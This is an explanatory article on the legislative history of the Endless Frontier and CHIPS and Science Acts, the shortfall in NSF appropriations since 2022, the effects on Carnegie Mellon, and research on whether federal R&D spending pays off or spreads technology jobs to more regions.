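Representative Jake LaTurner, a Kansas Republican, supported basic research but worried that Congress would raise funding to levels it couldn't sustain. At the hearing he predicted that Congress would pay for the administration's and Schumer's plans with a "one-time money dump" through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. Augustine agreed that spikes in funding do harm. He said that a research project takes about a decade to reach the market and that young people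 avoid fields in which jobs appear and then vanish.

Jahanian told LaTurner that discoveries often go through "long, unpredictable incubation periods" before anyone benefits, so investment has to be sustained. That supports LaTurner's principle but does not address the difficulty he raised of keeping up higher spending after a rapid increase. Doubling a budget in five years takes growth of about 15 percent a year. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, mentioned a resolution calling for 4 percent a year, which would double a budget in about 18 years.

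Beyer also said the underlying problem was that one Congress can't bind the next. The only solution he saw was mandatory spending, which continues without a new vote each year. Moniz gave the example of a charge of a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity, which would raise about $4 billion a year for research on managing carbon dioxide. Jahanian proposed no such mechanism. LaTurner's forecast about procedure was wrong, since the sponsors took the bill through ordinary committee and floor debate, but it was a reasonable worry about any plan to double spending quickly.

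### What the Senate committee left of the bill

The ordinary process also caused problems. The Commerce Committee approved more than 50 amendments, according to the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities' *Endless Frontier Act and NSF for the Future Act Update*. One moved $17 billion from the new directorate to the Energy Department, and another added a NASA bill. Senators also debated a crackdown on selling shark fins.

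Hammond, who had supported the original plan, then counted what remained for new research at NSF. His figures cover five years.

| Part of NSF's funding after the committee's amendments | $ billions |
|---|---|
| Technology directorate | 29.0 |
| of which its core research and development | 4.35 |
| Rest of NSF | 54.9 |
| of which new money | 12.9 |
| of which new money for science education | 8.23 |

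Most of the $54.9 billion would only have continued NSF's existing budget. Subtracting the education money from the new $12.9 billion leaves about $4.7 billion, and adding the directorate's core research funding brings the total to roughly $9 billion. Hammond therefore wrote that a bill sold as a boost of about $100 billion contained less than $10 billion for "anything resembling research or development". He put all the new spending at less than $40 billion, although his figures add up to nearly $42 billion.

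Comparing Hammond's $9 billion with the original $100 billion overstates the cut. The $9 billion excludes university technology centers and test beds, where researchers would also have worked, and the 2020 bill had already reserved much of its money for those. With the same exclusions, the original plan contained about $35 billion, of which $20 billion was uncommitted and $15 billion was for NSF's existing science directorates. By that rough measure, the committee removed about three quarters of the new research money.

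Whether this ruined the bill depends on the bill's purpose. Hammond wanted an independent agency that would help companies turn research into production. He pointed to solar panels, which became cheap mainly because manufacturers learned to make them better, while spending less than 1 percent of their revenue on research. He regarded the money moved to national laboratories and NSF's older programs as lost. *Make the Endless Frontier Act great again*, published in Matthew Yglesias's newsletter Slow Boring, calls the amended bill "a shadow of its former self".

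Johnson wrote that her committee had set out to "do no harm" to NSF's funding of fundamental research, and by that standard a smaller directorate and a larger share for the rest of NSF were improvements. Jahanian wanted to double research spending across the government, so the transfer to the Energy Department also mattered less to his case than to Hammond's. After the Senate passed the wider package by 68 votes to 32, Lewis-Burke Associates' *Congressional Update* (2021) said that the core of the legislation had not changed during Senate consideration. That is a fair description of the directorate and its ten technology areas, but not of its budget.

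### Carnegie Mellon's interest in the outcome

Hammond also complained that the amended bill "builds-in capture by academia and industry incumbents". Universities, including Carnegie Mellon, had lobbied for the legislation and would receive much of the money.

Carnegie Mellon spent $280.2 million of federal money on research in fiscal 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Table 18*. The Defense Department provided $107.2 million of this and NSF $78.9 million. The university ranked 68th in the country, with less than half a percent of the national total. If it had kept that share, a doubling of federal research spending would have brought it roughly another $280 million a year. It might have gained more, because Jahanian's list of priority technologies began with AI and robotics, two of the university's specialties.

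ProcurementExpress' *Audit 52298* (2022), a copy of a federal audit record, uses a broader count and puts the university's spending of federal money higher, at $460 million in the year to June 2022. That total includes $128.9 million under a contract for its Software Engineering Institute, a defense research center, and about $50 million in student loans.

Carnegie Mellon also had lobbyists working on the Endless Frontier Act, the NSF for the Future Act and the bill that became the CHIPS and Science Act, according to disclosures collected in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Carnegie Mellon University*. The disclosures don't show what the lobbyists asked for or whether any member of Congress agreed. Two of the lobbyists were Tim McNulty, who ran government relations, and Debra Tekavec, the director of federal relations. Both were still lobbying for the university in 2025, when its *Lobbying Report*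 (2025) listed support for AI research funding, for NSF, and for federal payments toward the overhead costs of research.

The public side of the campaign was modest. The university publicized Jahanian's testimony and posted a printable copy of his op-ed on a section of its website for supporters, called "ambassadors". The university also belonged to the Association of American Universities, which welcomed the Senate bill in April 2021 but by late May had "significant concerns" about provisions under debate.

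McNulty, Tekavec and Divyansh Kaushik, president of the Graduate Student Assembly, accompanied Jahanian to the White House signing in August 2022. Kaushik, a doctoral student in AI, had his own record as an advocate, and nothing shows that the university directed his advocacy. *Divyansh Kaushik* (Federation of American Scientists) describes his work on Capitol Hill on science and immigration and his key role in establishing a congressional caucus on graduate research. In *CHIPS and Science Highlights*, Kaushik (2022) complained that almost everyone had focused on how much money the bill authorized, and drew attention to its plans for training scientists.

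The university's announcement, *CMU President Jahanian Joined U.S. President at Signing* (2022), called him "an early proponent of the measure" and said that many on campus had "helped inform the legislative process". Neither phrase identifies a provision that he or anyone else at the university changed.

Whether federal research produces large benefits doesn't depend on whether a university president gains from it, and anyone can check Jahanian's figures against public statistics. His interest in the funding was also public. He testified as president of Carnegie Mellon, and the committee's page for the hearing lists a "Truth in Testimony" form for each witness, on which people from outside government disclose related federal grants and contracts.

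Jahanian's stake in research funding is a good reason to look at what he left out, such as any comparison between universities and other ways to help a struggling city. But people with less to gain agreed with him on the general case for research money. Hammond, who had complained about academic capture, told the same House committee in *The State of U.S. Science and Technology* (2025) that "robust federal science funding is indispensable" for American competitiveness.

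## What was funded after 2022 and how his claims have held up

Jahanian welcomed the CHIPS and Science Act as good for his region. When the House passed it on July 28, 2022, he said it "embodies the proven Pittsburgh model" of using research to create jobs and revive a region. At the signing twelve days later he said, "Now the real work begins", by which he meant getting universities, companies, government and workers to collaborate. He did not mention appropriations in that statement. Carnegie Mellon University announced that the act "provides tens of billions of dollars" for research and technology, but outside semiconductors the act only authorized most of that money and did not appropriate it.

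### Authorized and appropriated money

Congress mostly didn't provide the funding. The table combines figures, in billions of dollars, from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) and the National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Authorized for NSF | President's request | Appropriated | Appropriated as share of authorized |
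|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.90 | 10.49 | 9.88 | 83% |
| 2024 | 15.65 | 11.32 | 9.06 | 58% |
| 2025 | 16.71 | 10.18 | 9.06 | 54% |
| 2026 | 17.83 | 3.90 | 8.75 | 49% |
| 2027 | 18.92 | 3.96 | undecided | |

Over the law's first four years, Congress authorized $62.1 billion for NSF and appropriated $36.7 billion. About $1 billion of the 2023 money was a one-time supplement. Without it, NSF's budget in the law's first year would have been the same as the year before.

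Much of the gap opened before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. By fiscal 2024, NSF's funding was $6.6 billion below its authorized level. Congress and President Biden had agreed in 2023 to cap discretionary spending for two years as part of a deal on the debt limit, and Biden's own requests for NSF for 2024 and 2025 were billions below the law's targets. Trump then proposed cutting NSF's budget by 57 percent for 2026. Congress refused, but the $8.75 billion it provided was slightly less than NSF had received in 2022, even before adjusting for inflation.

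Congress has not settled the 2027 budget. The House's appropriators proposed $7 billion for NSF, a cut of 20 percent (McKenzie, 2026, *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump*). In November the Senate's appropriators proposed a modest increase (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). A stopgap law keeps the government running until December 11, 2026 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). The Coalition for National Science Funding, which lobbies for NSF, asked for $9.9 billion, about half of what the CHIPS and Science Act authorizes.

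Joel Widder, who has spent much of his career arguing for NSF, thinks authorizations like this one have done some harm. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026), he calculates that the agency's 2026 budget was almost exactly the same as its 2006 budget after inflation. Yet each authorization since 2007 gave NSF new duties, which it had to carry out whether or not Congress funded them. If he is right, the campaign Jahanian joined left NSF with more obligations and no more money to meet them.

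### The technology directorate and the regional programs

The technology directorate, TIP, exists but is much smaller than planned. It had $618 million in each of fiscal 2024 and 2025, compared with authorizations of $3.35 billion and $3.55 billion. About $252 million of the 2025 money went to small-business grants, a kind of program NSF had run for decades. The White House requested $350 million for each of 2026 and 2027, or 1 percent of the $35 billion a year that the original Endless Frontier Act would eventually have provided.

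Ernest Moniz warned in 2021 that a push for commercialization could change NSF's culture. TIP, with 7 percent of the agency's budget, was too small to change it much. The White House's 2027 request comes closer to what he feared. It would hold AI spending at $655 million while cutting engineering by 75 percent, mathematics and physical sciences by 67 percent, and the computing directorate that Jahanian once headed by 63 percent. AI would then take up about a sixth of NSF's budget, up from 7 percent in 2024. This differs from what Jahanian had asked for, which was AI money on top of support for every other field.

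TIP also plans "Tech Labs", full-time research teams that would run their own operations and receive money as they reach milestones. That resembles the DARPA model more than a normal NSF grant.

The regional programs most closely match Jahanian's wish to expand the geography of innovation. NSF's Regional Innovation Engines program pays groups of universities, companies and local governments to build up an industry in their area. NSF says the first two years of funding for nine Engines, $135 million, attracted more than $1.5 billion in matching commitments. In July 2026 it chose 12 more. The Commerce Department's technology hubs started smaller than planned, with about $504 million announced for 12 of them in July 2024, a twentieth of the $10 billion that Congress had authorized.

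West Virginia University leads one of the new Engines, with Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pittsburgh as partners. In a message on Carnegie Mellon's website, Jahanian said the Engine would receive up to $160 million from NSF over ten years for work on power grids and industrial energy, along with $161 million from other partners. Carnegie Mellon will lead much of the effort to turn the research into companies.

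Academic researchers still have only a small version of the computing resources that Jahanian wanted. The National AI Research Resource is a program to give them access to computers, data and AI models that they couldn't afford themselves. A federal task force estimated in January 2023 that the full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. For 2026, Senate appropriators recommended $30 million for the pilot and House appropriators recommended $25 million. In the spring of 2026, the Coalition for National Science Funding still described the program as "in a small pilot phase." The White House's 2027 request includes a larger sum, $81 million, for construction of a large NSF computing facility led by the University of Texas.

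### Cuts that Congress did not vote for

Since 2025, appropriations no longer guarantee that NSF will spend the money on schedule. In March 2025, Trump canceled $234 million that Congress had provided for research facilities, arguing that Congress had wrongly labeled it emergency spending. By July, NSF had reportedly lost a third of its staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. In April 2026, the White House dismissed NSF's entire governing board, and the seats were still empty in September, as Widder reports.

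Grants slowed too. In a May 2026 message on Carnegie Mellon University's website, Jahanian wrote that seven months into the fiscal year NSF had issued 25 percent of its usual number of awards and 43 percent of its usual funding, compared with the average of the previous five years. The average award had therefore grown, so far fewer researchers were getting money than the funding total alone suggests.

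When members of the House Science Committee asked about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said he didn't know the details and that NSF had to be "more deliberative". *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) also describes a proposed rule that would let political appointees, instead of expert reviewers, choose which research gets federal money. The September stopgap law paused that change (Kovac, 2026, *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*).

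### Effects at Carnegie Mellon

Carnegie Mellon cut its expenses by $33 million for the year that began in July 2025, paused raises and limited hiring, partly because of federal research cuts. In an August 2025 message on the university's website, Jahanian also reported that tuition from graduate students would be about $20 million below forecast, mainly because fewer had enrolled. Research support had grown by 24 percent since fiscal 2020, to more than $650 million, but new federal awards were already declining.

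He also worried about overhead payments, which cover costs such as laboratory buildings and administration. Federal agencies wanted to cap them at 15 percent, which would have cost Carnegie Mellon $40 million a year. The university says it joined two lawsuits against such caps in 2025.

Staff at the Software Engineering Institute were hit harder. In June 2025, the Defense Department renewed the university's contract to run the institute for five years, but the university later laid off 75 people there, a tenth of the staff. Theresa Mayer, the vice president for research, blamed shifting federal priorities and the institute's unusual finances as a federally funded center, Higher Ed Dive reports.

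The university as a whole continued to run a surplus. By May 2026 it had brought back raises, though Jahanian warned that its margin was narrowing and that federal research funding might have reached "a new and reduced baseline". The EDU Ledger's *A Record $3 Billion Gift Reshapes Carnegie Mellon’s Future* (2026) reports a gift of that size in October from the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin. The gift is more than ten times what the university spent on federally funded research in fiscal 2024. Few universities can expect anything similar, so if private gifts replace federal grants, research money will probably become more concentrated at fewer universities.

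### What Jahanian argues now

Since 2025, Jahanian's public statements have mostly defended existing funding. That March, he wrote in Carnegie Mellon University's *Navigating a Shifting Landscape* (2025) that the potential harm to the country's research "is real". He also kept working with politicians close to the administration. In July 2025, Carnegie Mellon hosted the Pennsylvania Energy and Innovation Summit at the request of Senator Dave McCormick, a Republican, and more than 900 technology and business leaders attended. Jahanian later said that the new energy Engine built on the summit's momentum.

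His fullest recent statement is a June 2026 interview in Scientific American, Nuwer's *Farnam Jahanian* (2026). It repeats much of his 2021 testimony, including the call for large bets on AI and other technologies alongside curiosity-driven research, but he doesn't ask for funding to be doubled. He says federal research funding faces "serious cuts" just when the country's competitiveness most depends on it.

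He also says that universities must "rebuild public trust in higher education" by showing what they do for society. In 2021 he had treated their value as something Congress already accepted. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Jahanian Says This Moment is Tailor-Made for CMU* (2026), an account of his annual address, he again discusses how the public sees higher education.

In 2021 Jahanian stressed how long discoveries can take to become useful, but he now wants to "dramatically shorten the distance between discovery and impact" and expects AI to help by speeding up research itself. He could hold both views, since AI may shorten some of the delay. But when a university president promises faster results, it becomes easier for Congress to judge research by how quickly it produces them, and foundational research usually does badly by that standard. Jahanian calls for rethinking how the country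 funds research but doesn't say what he would change.

### Does federal research pay?

In 2021 Jahanian relied mostly on success stories. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) estimates the average return, which includes the failures. This is hard to do because Congress may change research budgets in response to the economy, which also affects productivity directly. Fieldhouse and Mertens went through the history of appropriations since the Second World War for the Defense and Energy Departments, NASA, NIH and NSF. They picked out large changes that Congress had made for other reasons, such as the space race, and tracked innovation and productivity in the years that followed.

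Fieldhouse and Mertens found that American businesses became more productive after increases in nondefense R&D, though it took many years. They found no comparable effect for defense R&D. Their estimates imply a return of 150 to 300 percent, meaning that another dollar of accumulated public research raised business output by roughly $1.50 to $3 a year. They attribute about a quarter of postwar productivity growth in business to government-funded R&D. A later version of the paper gives somewhat lower but still very high figures.

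These estimates are good evidence for Jahanian's general claim, and much better evidence than the history of self-driving cars, but they are weaker evidence for doubling. They rest on a small number of large budget changes, including the buildup to the moon landings, and measure what past spending achieved on average. The next $86 billion might achieve less, especially if Congress added it faster than universities could train researchers. The estimates also don't show whether AI should get more of the money than, say, chemistry. The Congressional Research Service notes that some critics think more federal money has not produced more discovery, and want the money spent with more "creativity and precision". They could be right about recent grants even if the postwar average was excellent.

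The delay also means that nobody can yet judge the funding since 2022 by its economic results. Even if Congress had appropriated the full $62.1 billion, most of the gains would still be to come, as are most of the losses from appropriating less.

### Does public research money decide who leads in AI?

In 2021 Jahanian credited the American lead in AI to decades of federal research funding. Federal agencies did support much of the early field, including at Carnegie Mellon, but the history is less American than he suggested. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, taught at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s and has said he left for Canada partly because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money. Canadian public funding then supported him for years, and American companies built much of the industry that followed. Public research mattered a great deal to AI, but the industry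 didn't necessarily develop in the country that funded the research.

Companies now build the leading AI models. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied for first place on the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of AI ability. Both companies are American, and neither depends on NSF grants to train its models.

Computing power is a large part of the American advantage. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares two sites, so it doesn't measure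 the overall gap between the two countries. A gap of this kind depends on chips and private investment, so a larger NSF budget would have done little to create it.

McKenzie reports that China has overtaken the United States in total R&D spending. Jahanian's 2021 warning that China was catching up has held up well. But American companies still make the best AI models, so total R&D spending is a poor guide to who leads in AI.

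Federal money probably matters most for the supply of trained researchers and new ideas, where cuts would take years to show. Many of the researchers at American AI companies trained in university laboratories that relied on federal grants. Under the White House's 2027 budget request, NSF would fund only 7 percent of the proposals it receives, down from 19 percent, according to Widder. The administration's AI plan doesn't make up for this. Kovac reports that the $5 billion Kratsios promised in July 2026 for AI in science would come out of the budgets of NSF, NASA and other agencies, while overall research funding fell.

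### Can research spending spread technology jobs?

Jahanian's figure of 90 percent for five coastal metropolitan areas comes from a Brookings study, Atkinson, Muro and Whiton's *The Case for Growth Centers* (2019). It is their share of job growth in research-heavy industries between 2005 and 2017. Their share of all jobs in those industries rose from about 18 to 23 percent. The jobs did become more concentrated, but Jahanian's figure makes the concentration sound greater than it was.

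The concentration of technology jobs in a few large centers may have eased slightly for a while. *Superstars, rising stars, and the rest* (Muro and You, 2022) found that growth in these jobs slowed in some of the largest centers in 2020 and picked up in many smaller cities. Congress had not yet passed the CHIPS and Science Act, so the pandemic and remote work are much likelier causes than anything Jahanian proposed.

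The best historical evidence in his favor comes from Vannevar Bush's wartime research agency. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat 2023) compares places by how much of the agency's research they carried out. Places that did more developed larger clusters of invention and more high-technology jobs, an effect that lasted at least into the 1970s. Public research money can therefore change where industries grow. But the wartime program was enormous, and much of its money went to places that already had strong laboratories, such as MIT, so it is weaker evidence of what a few million dollars a year can do for a region without them.

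NSF's figures for its Engines don't yet show whether the program has brought jobs and new companies to the chosen regions. Matching commitments are promises of money, and some partners might have spent it anyway. In central Florida, NSF reports that its Engine received nearly $15 million and attracted $2.5 million in further support, and that a $470 million semiconductor plant followed, but it doesn't show that the Engine brought the plant there. To measure the program's effect, NSF would have to compare jobs and new companies in the chosen regions with those in similar regions that applied but weren't selected.
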